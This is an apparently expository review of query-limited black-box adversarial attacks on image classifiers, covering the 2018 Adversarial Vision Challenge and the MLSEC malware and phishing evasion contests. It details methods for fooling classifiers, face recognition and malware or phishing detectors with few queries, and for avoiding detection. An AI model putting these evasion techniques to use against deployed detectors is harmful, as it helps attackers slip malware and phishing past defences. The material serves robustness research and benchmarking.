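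A simple calculation shows how much B probes can reveal. Assume that the boundary is flat near the current image and that the probes are random Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. Each probe has some component along the true direction, and the label gives the sign of that component. Once the attacker has reversed the failures, every probe contributes a positive amount in the true direction, on average √(2/π), or about 0.8. The contributions of B probes therefore add up to about 0.8 · B. In each of the other directions the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving an error of about √B. There are almost d such directions, so the errors together have a length of about √(Bd). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is then about

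√(2/π) · B / √(Bd + (2/π) · B(B − 1))

A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate, and 0 means that the estimate is at right angles to the truth.

| Probes | All 12,288 dimensions | 300 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 4,100 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

If the boundary is flat, these cosines determine the perturbation size. When the nearest adversarial example is at distance 1, an attacker who moves from the original in a direction with cosine c reaches the boundary at distance 1/c. After 100 probes, that distance is about 14 in the full space and 2.4 in the 300-dimensional one. Reaching 2.4 in the full space takes about 4,100 probes, so knowing which 300 dimensions matter saves about 4,000 queries.

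Shrinking the search does not help without such knowledge. A random choice of 300 dimensions captures about 16% of the true direction's length, because √(300/12,288) ≈ 0.16. The overall cosine falls to 0.42 × 0.16, or about 0.07, which is no better than searching the full space. The attacker gains only if the chosen dimensions capture more than about 17% of the length.

Smooth patterns make good probes for photographs. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) describes an attack called qFool, which adds noise to the original image until the label changes, estimates the boundary's direction at that point, and then searches from the original in the same direction. This works if the boundary is nearly flat between that point and the place where the search reaches it. A variant draws its probes from a 75-by-75 set of smooth patterns, which has about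 a ninth as many dimensions as the images.

After about 10,000 queries against ResNet-50, the typical change per pixel value was 8.6 for the Boundary Attack, 2.6 for qFool and 1.6 for qFool with smooth patterns. The Carlini-Wagner attack, with full access, needed only 0.12. If the smooth patterns captured the whole direction, the formula predicts that they would at least halve the perturbation. They reduced it by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 on the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, so some of the direction probably lies outside the smooth patterns.

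A surrogate model is another source of prior knowledge. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines the gradients of surrogates with random probes and uses labels from the target to set the weight of each. The attacker then starts with a few promising directions instead of thousands of arbitrary ones.

### Black-box and white-box access as ends of one scale

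An attacker with no queries knows nothing specific about the target's answers, while one with unlimited queries could learn its label for every possible input. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) therefore treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale set by the number of queries, and ask how many queries an attacker needs to get much of the way from black-box to white-box access.

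The analysis covers classifiers with two labels and perturbations of limited size. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker cause at least half as many errors as the best possible white-box attacker, with a probability of at least 99% over the random choice of training data. If the best white-box attack fools a classifier on 60% of inputs, the attacker using queries must fool it on at least 30%.

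This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct labels and the learning algorithm. It lacks only the training examples and any random choices made during training. With those, it could train an identical model itself and would need no queries. After the last query, the attacker must commit to one rule for altering every possible input. The definition therefore counts all queries together, unlike a contest that sets a query budget per image. It fits an attacker who uses queries to train a surrogate model and then works only on the surrogate.

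Głuch and Urbanke's main result is a lower bound, which rests on a counting argument. Each answer is a yes or a no, so q answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases, and the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that any single rule succeeds against at most a share p of the classifiers that training might have produced. Together the rules then cover at most 2^q · p of them. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, it follows that

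q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / p)

For p = one in a million and κ = 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The bound is higher when training could have produced many different boundaries that each require a different attack. One example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke show that, on a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries needed to attack this classifier grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. For quadratic neural networks on another artificial task, it grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions.

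These results rule out some attacks that use few queries, but they don't supply a practical attack. The bound in the example is 20 queries and allows for an attacker with unlimited computing power, whereas HopSkipJump uses thousands of queries on a single image. The theory does show that the access gained from 1,000 queries depends on the model's boundary. An attacker gets close to white-box access when the boundary is simple and predictable, but remains far from it when the boundary is irregular.

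### When a larger budget changes the ranking

Attacks improve at different speeds, so a single query budget can't give a complete ranking. Chen and colleagues measured the median L2 distance that three attacks had reached after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries. One of them, Opt Attack, uses binary search to measure the distance to the boundary in one direction, then adjusts the direction to reduce that distance. The table shows untargeted attacks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

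| Images | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | Opt Attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | Opt Attack | 6.79 | 3.76 | 2.07 |
| MNIST | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |

On ImageNet, Opt Attack beats the Boundary Attack by more than a factor of two at 5,000 queries but loses to it by almost as much at 20,000. On MNIST, the lead changes twice between the two. HopSkipJump leads throughout, but on MNIST its advantage over the Boundary Attack has almost disappeared by the end. The targeted version of qFool also starts well ahead of the Boundary Attack, which overtakes it at about 100,000 queries.

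Reversals are just as common when attacks are measured by the share of images they fool within a fixed perturbation size. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran targeted attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and allowed each pixel value to change by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. RayS, one of the attacks they compared, changes all pixel values by the same amount and searches only for which values to raise and which to lower, first in large blocks and then in smaller ones. Bounce estimates the boundary's direction, as HopSkipJump does.

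| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| Bounce | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |

RayS would rank above Bounce in a contest capped at 1,000 queries, but far below it in one capped at 5,000. The curve for RayS probably flattens because on many images it never finds a pattern that leads to the target class. Unlike the other three attacks, RayS did not start from a picture of that class.

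The flat-boundary formula shows that the query budget can also change which defence ranks higher. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at distance 2 for model A and at distance 1 for model B. The attacker knows which 300 dimensions matter for model A but has to search all 12,288 for model B. After 1,000 probes, the attacker reaches a distance of about 2.4 on model A and 4.5 on model B, so model B looks almost twice as robust. After 100,000 probes, the distances are 2.0 and 1.1. The ranking reverses at about 5,800 probes. A contest needs a large budget to measure how far away the boundary is, because with a small one it mainly measures how hard the boundary is to find.

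The published measurements for real defences are less dramatic. Yuan and colleagues used the GuidedRay attack on two CIFAR-10 models, one defended by standard adversarial training and the other by a variant called TRADES. At 500 queries, the attack fooled the first model on 1.9% of images and the second on 3.1%. Standard adversarial training's apparent advantage is only 12 images in 1,000, which could be due to chance, and the two models tied at 3,000 and 5,000 queries.

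### Misleading comparisons

Published query counts often leave out failed attacks. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compared six label-only attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image and pixel values changed by up to 13 out of 255. Against ResNet-50, RayS succeeded on 98.8% of images and HopSkipJump on 12.7%, but their successful attacks took about the same number of queries on average, 1,244 and 1,220. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages become about 1,300 for RayS and 8,900 for HopSkipJump.

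HopSkipJump's low success rate is puzzling, because in Chen and colleagues' own test on ResNet-50, the median image needed a change of only about 4 out of 255 after 5,000 queries. More than half of the attacks would therefore have succeeded under Wang and colleagues' rules, using half the allowed queries. The two teams used different images and probably different trained weights, and they may have run different versions of the attack. Whatever the cause, an attack's success rate in one paper is a poor guide to its performance in another.

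Comparisons also mislead when one attack uses more information than another. Suya and colleagues' *SoK* examines ODS-RGF, an attack that uses scores from the target and four surrogate models. It needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, a random search without surrogates. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates, trying transfer attacks first and using Square Attack only on the images on which those failed. The average fell to 117 queries, less than a tenth of what ODS-RGF needed.

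Even for attacks that send no queries, limiting steps rather than time can change which attack does better. Suya and colleagues compared two transfer attacks, MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse when both ran for 100 steps, but better when both ran for 30 minutes, because it completed about twice as many steps in that time.

### Query efficiency in 2025 and 2026

Untargeted attacks on undefended models now rarely need more than 1,000 queries. In 2024, Wang and colleagues' attack, ADBA, succeeded about 90% of the time within that budget, compared with about 80% for RayS and less than 30% for HopSkipJump and two versions of Opt Attack.

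ADBA saves queries by comparing directions without measuring them exactly. RayS spends about ten queries on a binary search for each direction. ADBA tries two directions at the same distance, and repeats this at new distances until only one of them fools the model. If each direction has an even chance of success at each distance, exactly one succeeds half of the time. The attack then needs two attempts on average, or about four queries, to compare a pair. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the refined version used an average of between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per pair.

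More recent work focuses on the attack's starting direction. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate noise that is strongest in the frequencies at which the original picture varies most, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the decision boundary in this direction lay at an average change of 20 out of 255, compared with 93 for ordinary Gaussian noise and 132 for the uniform pattern RayS starts with. The attack then flips whole patches of the pattern instead of single pixel values, which cuts the search from about 150,000 dimensions to between 6,000 and 20,000.

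Under their bound, it takes about 15 trillion random guesses to guarantee an even chance of finding a direction with a cosine of 0.1 on a 32-by-32 colour image. The number actually needed may be far lower, but averaging is clearly much better, since about 50 probes give the same cosine by the formula above.

Targeted attacks remain much harder. In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported that GuidedRay beat five other label-only attacks at every query budget they tested. But at 1,000 queries, it succeeded on only 31% of CIFAR-10 images and 5% of images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It reached 25% on ImageNet, where the rules allowed pixel values to change by up to 51 out of 255, enough to be plainly visible.

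Prior knowledge makes up for missing queries here too. On ImageNet, a pattern derived from a picture of the target class led to that class in 10% of cases, compared with 0.5% for a pattern derived from an unrelated picture. With 30 pictures of the target class instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate at 1,000 queries rose from 25% to 51%, which was higher than the 40% it achieved with one picture and 5,000 queries.

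Extra queries have helped attackers much less against defended models. On the CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training, GuidedRay succeeded on 2.6% of images after 1,000 queries and 5.7% after 5,000, and none of the other attacks tested exceeded 1.3%.

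## What did the 1,000-query cap do in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge?

The Adversarial Vision Challenge, which opened in July 2018, allowed attackers 1,000 queries per image. The best-known label-only attack at the time, the Boundary Attack, still left visible noise in a picture after that many queries. The contest had received well over 3,000 submissions by the deadline on 1 November. Brendel and colleagues count 352 participants in the track for robust models, 96 in the one for untargeted attacks and 63 in the one for targeted attacks.

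### Rules and scoring

The models had to sort 64-by-64-pixel colour photographs into the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 images. The organisers thought entrants would need too much computation for full ImageNet, and that the pictures in CIFAR-10 were so small that even people often struggle to recognise them. They collected the test photographs themselves and kept them secret until the contest ended.

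An attack program received a photograph, its correct label and, in the targeted track, the class it had to make the model predict. It could send the model any image and got back only the predicted class. After 1,000 queries for a photograph, the interface returned an error. The organisers ran each pair of attack and model on an isolated network so that the two programs couldn't exchange anything else.

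Both scores depend on the L2 distance d between the original photograph s and the altered one ŝ:

attack score = median of d(s, ŝ) over all photographs and the five best models

model score = median over all photographs of the smallest d(s, ŝ) that any of the five best attacks found

Attackers wanted a low score and defenders a high one. If an attack failed, the organisers recorded the distance to a uniform grey image instead. Ecosyste.ms' *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a copy of the contest software's documentation, specifies that pixel values run from 0 to 1 in this calculation. A distance of 1 corresponds to a typical change of 2.3 per pixel value on the usual 0–255 scale.

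Suppose four attacks fool a model on one photograph at distances of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4, and a fifth attack fails. The model's result for that photograph is 1.5, the smallest of the four distances. A defence's result on each photograph therefore came from the best of five attacks, which together could send up to 5,000 queries.

The median was more favorable to attackers. An attack that succeeds at distances of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 on three photographs and fails on two others scores 1.5, the same as if it had succeeded on those two at 1.6. Transfer attacks tend to work either quickly or not at all, so this scoring suited them as long as they worked on more than half of the photographs.

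The organisers planned to update the five best attacks and models every two weeks but did so only twice before the final. They also planned to accept one submission per track every 24 hours but later allowed five. They scored each submission against the current five opponents on 200 validation photographs and used 500 new photographs for the final.

Models also had to be stateless and deterministic. A stateless model remembers nothing about earlier images. That rule was meant to stop models from memorising the original photographs and recognising altered copies of them. A deterministic model always gives the same answer for the same image. Without this requirement, an image could fool the model when the attack tried it but not when the organisers scored it.

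### Between no queries and full gradients

Brendel and colleagues gave attackers more access than they had at NIPS 2017, where they could make no queries, but less than in the team's own Robust Vision Benchmark, where they could request scores and gradients. Queries let an attacker tailor each image to a particular model. The organisers withheld scores and gradients partly because systems such as autonomous cars don't reveal them, and partly because defenders can mask them so easily that attackers can rarely use them.

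Labels are hard to mask because a classifier must output them to be useful. Brendel and colleagues therefore expected label-only attacks to be much harder to defend against than transfer or gradient attacks. They wanted the contest to produce label-only attacks that needed fewer queries, and a query cap gives entrants a direct reason to develop them.

The published rules give no reason for choosing 1,000 rather than 500 or 5,000. The organisers' cost estimates suggest one.

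### What a thousand queries cost

Brendel and colleagues considered a contest with 100 attacks, 100 models and 200 photographs. Running every attack against every model would take

100 × 100 × 200 × 1,000 = 2 billion queries.

The rules gave a model up to 40 milliseconds to classify an image, so the total time could reach 80 million seconds, or about 925 days on one graphics processor (GPU).

The organisers used elimination rounds instead. In the first round, every attack was tested against every model on ten photographs, which took up to 46 GPU-days. The better half of the attacks and the better half of the models advanced. That left a quarter of the pairs, so the second round took half as much GPU time even though it used 20 photographs. The rounds continued until ten attacks and ten models remained, which were then tested against each other on the full set. All the rounds together took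 at most 82 GPU-days. The drawback was that a good model could be eliminated by bad luck after ten unfavourable photographs.

The organisers closed submissions for 72 hours during each development evaluation, so even the reduced procedure, which took 82 GPU-days, needed at least 27 GPUs running at once. The full comparison would have needed more than 300 GPUs.

Routine scoring probably took more computing time. Each submission was tested against five opponents on 200 photographs, which required up to a million queries, or 11 GPU-hours at 40 milliseconds per query. For 3,000 submissions, that comes to almost 1,400 GPU-days. The true figure must have been lower, because many models answer faster and some attacks don't use all their queries. Amazon donated $65,000 of cloud computing to cover the evaluation.

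All of these figures grow in proportion to the cap. With 10,000 queries per photograph, the elimination rounds would have taken up to 820 GPU-days, and a single submission more than four and a half. The organisers mention their budget only as the reason for the elimination rounds, but they could hardly have afforded a much higher cap. They also limited attacks to 900 seconds per ten photographs. If that included the time the model took to answer, an attack on the slowest permitted model could have made at most 2,250 queries per photograph, even under a higher cap.

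### The winning attacks

Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann of ÉTS Montreal won the untargeted track with an attack that used surrogate models to choose directions for changing an image and queries to find how far to move. Rony and Hafemann explain in *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge* that the attack takes two directions from each surrogate, the gradient and the direction towards a nearby adversarial example that their own method, DDN, finds on the surrogate. The attack moves away from the original photograph in each direction, in growing steps, until the target model's label changes, and then locates the boundary by binary search. It keeps the closest of the resulting images and uses its remaining queries to improve it with the Boundary Attack.

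The entry had 11 surrogates, each of which gave two directions to search, for a total of 22. If each search took about 15 queries, the searches used about 330 and left two-thirds of the budget for the last step. Six of the surrogates were adversarially trained. Rony and Hafemann found that when the target was also adversarially trained, the gradient of one of these surrogates reached the target's boundary over a much shorter distance than the gradient of an ordinary surrogate.

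In the targeted track, the same approach often found nothing, because a straight line had to reach one particular class out of 200. In those cases, the attack submitted a training image of the target class, and it still finished third in the track.

Petuum-CMU, a team from the company Petuum, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Virginia, won the targeted track and came third in the untargeted one. It put most of its effort into the surrogates, training two networks to withstand adversarial examples and averaging their outputs. For each photograph, the team ran three standard gradient attacks on these surrogates to make three adversarial images, checked which ones fooled the target, and submitted whichever of those was closest to the original.

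As published, this algorithm needs only three of the 1,000 queries. The submitted program may have used more, for example to try each attack at several sizes. But the method never uses the target's outputs to choose a new direction, so the team won the targeted track while making little use of the queries the cap allowed.

The runners-up in the untargeted track, Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University, relied much more on queries. Their evolutionary attack starts from an adversarial image made on one surrogate, a baseline model that the organisers had given to everyone. It then proceeds like the Boundary Attack, but searches 300 dimensions instead of 12,288. At each step it draws 10 × 10 × 3 random numbers, enlarges them into a smooth 40-by-40 pattern and applies this to the middle of the picture, where the main object usually is.

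The attack also records which of the 300 numbers have changed in successful steps and varies those more, but it probably had little time to benefit from this. It targets one success in five steps, so 1,000 queries give about 200 updates, and each update gives the new information a weight of only 0.1%. After 200 updates, the initial setting, in which all 300 numbers vary equally, still carries about 82% of the weight. Most of the attack's performance must therefore have come from the small search space and the good starting image.

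Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl of the research institute fortiss took second place in the targeted track. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, explain how they changed the steps of the Boundary Attack. They replaced its random noise with Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern from computer graphics. The best defences of 2017 had filtered out fine-grained noise, so they expected smooth patterns to work better. They also mixed in the gradient of a surrogate:

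η′ = (1 − w) · η + w · g

Here η is the random step, g is the component of the surrogate's gradient perpendicular to the line between the current image and the original, and w is the surrogate's weight, which the team set to 0.5. If the surrogate is misleading, the random step can still make progress, so the attack slows down in cases where a plain transfer attack would fail.

Brunner and colleagues measured what each change contributed in the contest, against the five best models and with 1,000 queries per photograph.

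| Attack | Median L2 distance | Typical change per pixel value (0–255) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: Boundary Attack | 20.2 | 46 |
| Targeted: with Perlin noise | 15.1 | 35 |
| Targeted: with Perlin noise and surrogates | 9.5 | 22 |
| Untargeted: random guessing, ordinary noise | 11.15 | 26 |
| Untargeted: random guessing, Perlin noise | 4.28 | 10 |

The random-guessing attack adds a pattern of a set size to the original photograph and reduces that size whenever a pattern fools the model. It uses no surrogate and never follows the boundary. With Perlin noise, it was still good enough for the top ten of the untargeted track.

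### Did the cap reward querying or surrogates?

The untargeted scores are the best evidence. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* lists the five lowest scores without team names. The table matches the first four to teams by final place, assuming the leaderboard shows the final result.

| Place | Team | Score | Surrogates | Main use of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
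| 1 | Rony and Hafemann | 1.600 | 11, mostly their own | Find the boundary in 22 directions, then refine |
| 2 | Cheng and Dong | 1.639 | One public baseline | Random search in 300 dimensions |
| 3 | Petuum-CMU | 2.124 | One, trained for robustness | Check finished images |
| 4 | Shi and Wang | 2.224 | Not published for the contest entry | Remove unnecessary noise |

Cheng and Dong came within 2.5% of the winners although their only surrogate was available to every entrant. They beat Petuum-CMU, which used a specially trained surrogate, by 23%. So in this track, skilful querying could make up for ordinary surrogates, and surrogates alone were not enough to win.

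In the targeted track, by contrast, good surrogate models seem to have mattered more than efficient querying. Petuum-CMU won with a method that barely queried the target model, ahead of Brunner and Diehl, who queried efficiently but whose only surrogates were the organisers' two baseline models. Even so, adding surrogates to Brunner and Diehl's attack reduced the perturbation by 37%, compared with 25% for Perlin noise. Far fewer directions are useful in a targeted attack, so guidance from a surrogate saves more queries.

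Yucheng Shi and Siyu Wang's team finished fourth in both tracks, according to their research group, TJUMM. *Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) describes a two-stage attack. The first stage follows the surrogate's gradient downhill, away from the boundary, and then uphill, in the hope of reaching the target's boundary by a shorter route. The second trims the noise, first halving it in groups of pixel values and later deleting a random 1% at a time, and undoes any change after which the target gives the correct label again. Trimming needs only the target's labels. The downhill phase, as published, also uses the target's error, which contestants couldn't see, so the contest entry must have differed.

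The Petuum-CMU team and the team of Rony and Hafemann also entered two of the three best defences. The scoring formula makes no exception for a team's own model. If the organisers also made no exception, about a fifth of each team's attack score came from attacking a defence it had trained itself, using surrogates trained in a similar way. That would have given these teams an advantage that others could not match by querying more skilfully.

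### The winning defences

All three winning defences used adversarial training, and none relied on denoising or random resizing, which had done so well in 2017. Brunner and colleagues also noticed that denoisers were missing from the best models.

Petuum-CMU won with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, train the model f to minimise the average of

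ℓ(f(X), Y) + (1/λ) · max ℓ(f(X), f(X′))

The first term is the error on an ordinary image X with the correct label Y. The second compares the model's output for X with its output for X′, the image within a small distance of X for which the outputs differ most. Reducing this difference pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. λ sets the balance between the two terms. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a white-box attack from 27% to 51%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91% to 82%.

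The contest probably made defenders care about both accuracy on untouched photographs and robustness to attack. A model that mislabels an untouched photograph should score zero on it, because the attacker doesn't have to change anything. If a model mislabels 30% of the photographs, its median score falls in the lowest third of its scores on the rest. Petuum-CMU combined three TRADES networks of different depths and gave the deepest network half of the total weight.

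The Wilson team from Tsinghua University came second. It trained its models on adversarial examples from white-box attacks and from surrogates. For the surrogate examples, it stopped each attack as soon as the image fooled an already hardened model, so each example was no stronger than necessary. Examples made without early stopping didn't improve the defence. Adversarial training had made the models less accurate on ordinary images, so the team then combined three networks, mainly to recover some of that accuracy.

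Rony and Hafemann's defence came third. They trained a single network on the closest adversarial examples that DDN could find, which fitted a contest that scored models by the distance to the closest adversarial example.

Zhang and colleagues report that the winning defence, which used their method TRADES, beat the runner-up by 11.4% in mean L2 distance. This isn't the official margin, because the contest ranked models by the median. In their white-box tests on CIFAR-10, where each pixel value could change by up to 8 out of 255, TRADES kept 56.6% accuracy, against 47.0% for standard adversarial training. At least on that dataset, its advantage did not depend on limiting the attacker's queries.

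### Testing the defences with full access

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues compared the three winning defences with two baseline models, an ordinary ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 with an older form of adversarial training. They attacked all five models with the five baseline attacks from the first round, the five winning untargeted attacks, and four white-box gradient attacks.

The winning defences were much more robust than the baselines against attackers with 1,000 queries, but the improvement carried over to the white-box attacks only "to a small extent". Judging the progress of defences by the contest scores alone would therefore overestimate it. The small improvement against white-box attacks still suggests that the winners had moved the decision boundary and not merely made it harder for attackers to find.

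With 1,000 queries, the winning attacks came much closer to the white-box attacks than the baseline attacks had. Brendel and colleagues credit this to more efficient querying. But the winners had both better surrogates and better search methods, and the organisers didn't test the two separately.

Entrants had weeks to adapt their attacks to the leading models, but the four gradient attacks in the later test were standard ones that nobody had adapted. A white-box attacker who studied each defence might have found even smaller perturbations, so the advantage of full access over 1,000 queries could be larger than the organisers measured.

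### How the stateless rule helped attackers

The organisers introduced the stateless rule to prevent cheating, but it also excluded defences that rely on remembering earlier queries. Attacks that search for the boundary send unusual queries. A binary search sends about ten blends of the same two pictures, and the Boundary Attack sends hundreds of nearly identical ones. A stateful defence could detect this pattern and block the sender or return misleading answers. Models in the contest could not refuse to answer either, because the organisers counted any valid image that a model failed to classify as a successful attack.

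Outside a contest, attackers have to consider this risk. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) lists avoiding system administrators' suspicion as one reason to use fewer queries, along with saving money and time. In the contest, attackers faced no penalty for using up to 1,000 queries.

The restriction applied only to models. An attack program could store every answer and use it to choose the next query. The rules also didn't prohibit using information from one photograph to attack the next, although the winning teams don't describe doing so.

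Allowing stateful models would have created a different problem, because every query in the contest came from an attacker and a model could have treated them all as hostile without penalty. A real service also has honest customers, some of whom upload the same picture several times. To test a stateful defence fairly, the organisers would have had to mix in ordinary traffic and penalise false alarms.

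Such a contest would probably have favoured different attacks. Petuum-CMU's published algorithm sends three finished images per photograph, so it might have escaped notice. The evolutionary attack and the Biased Boundary Attack, which send a long series of similar images, would have been much easier to detect.

### What other caps might have done

The organisers didn't repeat the final with a different cap, so the cap's effect on the ranking can only be inferred. Experiments on other models give some idea of it. Brunner and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against an undefended classifier. They counted an attack as successful if the L2 distance between the altered image and the original was no larger than if every pixel value had changed by about 13 out of 255.

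| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | 7% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Boundary Attack | 1% | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 4% | 10% | 48% | 85% |

The transfer attack led at 500 queries, but the Biased Boundary Attack had overtaken it by 1,000. The transfer attack used only one weak surrogate model in this comparison. Petuum-CMU had much better surrogates and still led at 1,000 queries in the contest, but its method would have gained little from more queries. With a cap of 5,000 or 10,000, Brunner and Diehl might well have won the targeted track.

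A larger cap would also have reduced the advantage of searching fewer dimensions. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) tests a version of the evolutionary attack on face-recognition models. The table shows the typical change per pixel value, on the 0–255 scale, needed to stop one of these models from matching two photographs of the same person.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
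|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 39 | 25 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Opt Attack | 28 | 14 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Evolutionary attack | 10 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The evolutionary attack's perturbations were about a quarter the size of the Boundary Attack's at 1,000 queries and a tenth at 5,000, but only slightly smaller at 100,000. A very high cap would have made the two attacks hard to tell apart. Opt Attack again beat the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but did worse than it at 10,000.

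A much lower cap would have favoured attacks that relied on surrogate models. With 100 queries, Rony and Hafemann would have had fewer than five for each of their 22 directions and none left for refinement. Cheng and Dong could have tried only 100 random steps. Petuum-CMU's algorithm, as published, would have produced the same images with either cap.

For the defences, a higher cap would mainly have given more accurate distances. A later robustness test based on RayS allows 40,000 queries, and according to its instructions, copied on uithub, a lower limit may make the measured distances inaccurate. All three winners of the 2018 contest used similar training, so their order might have stayed the same under a higher cap even as their scores fell. The rules required finalists to publish their code, so someone with enough GPUs could still test this.

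## What happens when queries are counted in the ranking instead of capped?

A hard cap like the 1,000-query limit of 2018 gives attackers no reason to stop early. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) instead allowed unlimited queries but broke ties in favour of the team that had sent the fewest. The organisers introduced this rule in the contest's second year and dropped it in the fourth, which allows a rough comparison of editions with and without it.

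| Edition | What attackers could see | How queries affected the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Code and parameters of three malware detectors | Not at all; a tie went to whoever finished first |
| 2020 | One malware detector in full, labels from two hidden ones | A tie went to the fewest queries |
| 2021 | Labels from six malware detectors, scores from seven phishing detectors | A tie went to the fewest queries |
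| 2022 | Scores from eight phishing detectors and a face-recognition model | Not at all |

### From a race to a count

In the malware tracks, attackers received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to alter them so that the detectors classified them as harmless. Each altered program still had to behave like the original, which the organisers checked by running it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Attackers earned one point for each detector a program evaded, so the maximum score against three detectors was 150.

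Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* sets out the 2019 rules. The security company Endgame, which later became part of Elastic, co-sponsored the contest and defended white-box access by arguing that obscurity provides no security. The targets were three weak detectors. The organisers had tuned them to flag all 50 original programs, so two of them also flagged more than half of all harmless programs.

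About 70 people registered and 11 got past at least one detector, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*. Two of them reached 150 points on the same day, and the one who finished a few hours earlier won.

Microsoft (2020), the next sponsor, announced a black-box contest in which attackers would receive only labels and their query totals would count towards the final ranking. Defenders could now enter, but only two submitted a valid detector. The organisers added a third, whose design and training data were publicly known. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered, five got a working program past at least one detector, and the detectors checked programs 5,654 times in total.

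The organisers noticed that people submitted much more slowly than in 2019 and seemed cautious, which they attributed to the new tie-break. This explanation is plausible, because hiding two of the detectors should have made people submit faster, since they could no longer test everything on their own machines. However, the only evidence is the organisers' impression, because they published no submission rates for either year.

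The winning attackers were Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of SECRET, a security research group at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil. They scored all 150 points with 741 queries. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) defines the query count as the number of times a team's programs were tested. Sending 50 programs to three detectors once seems to count as 150 queries, the exact total for the third-placed team. If so, the winners tried about five versions of each program.

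In the last hours, Ryan Reeves also appeared to reach the maximum score, and the organisers concluded that he had won the tie-break because he had used fewer queries than SECRET. They then discovered that for the final five days their platform had accepted every altered program as working, even those that crashed. After the correction, only SECRET had 150 points, so the tie-break did not decide first place, though it had probably changed how people worked.

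### One team's count becomes another's budget

The tie-break mattered much more in a new 2021 track, where attackers altered ten phishing pages. The altered pages had to look exactly like the originals in a browser, and a page got past a detector if the detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. With seven detectors, the maximum score was 70 points, and submitting all ten pages to every detector took 70 calls. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) gives the results.

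| Place | Points | Calls | Calls per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 | 143 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 40 | 1,113 | 28 |
| 7 | 36 | 129 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 98 | 25 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 | 36,741 |

A team from the security company Kaspersky won first place. Its members had planned to copy the detectors by training surrogate models on the detectors' scores for a large number of pages. But when they entered, the leader had 70 points from 343 calls, so they needed a perfect score with at most 342 calls to win.

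That ruled out copying the detectors. Setting aside 70 calls for the final entry would have left 272, enough to get scores from all seven detectors for only 38 pages, and 38 pages are far too few to train useful copies. Kaspersky's team relied instead on its experience of how criminals disguise phishing pages, and on luck. Because the last three detectors often gave the same score, the team tested new ideas on a single detector to save calls. It had about 50 calls left when nine of its ten pages had passed. The team thought the restriction probably made the contest a bit more realistic.

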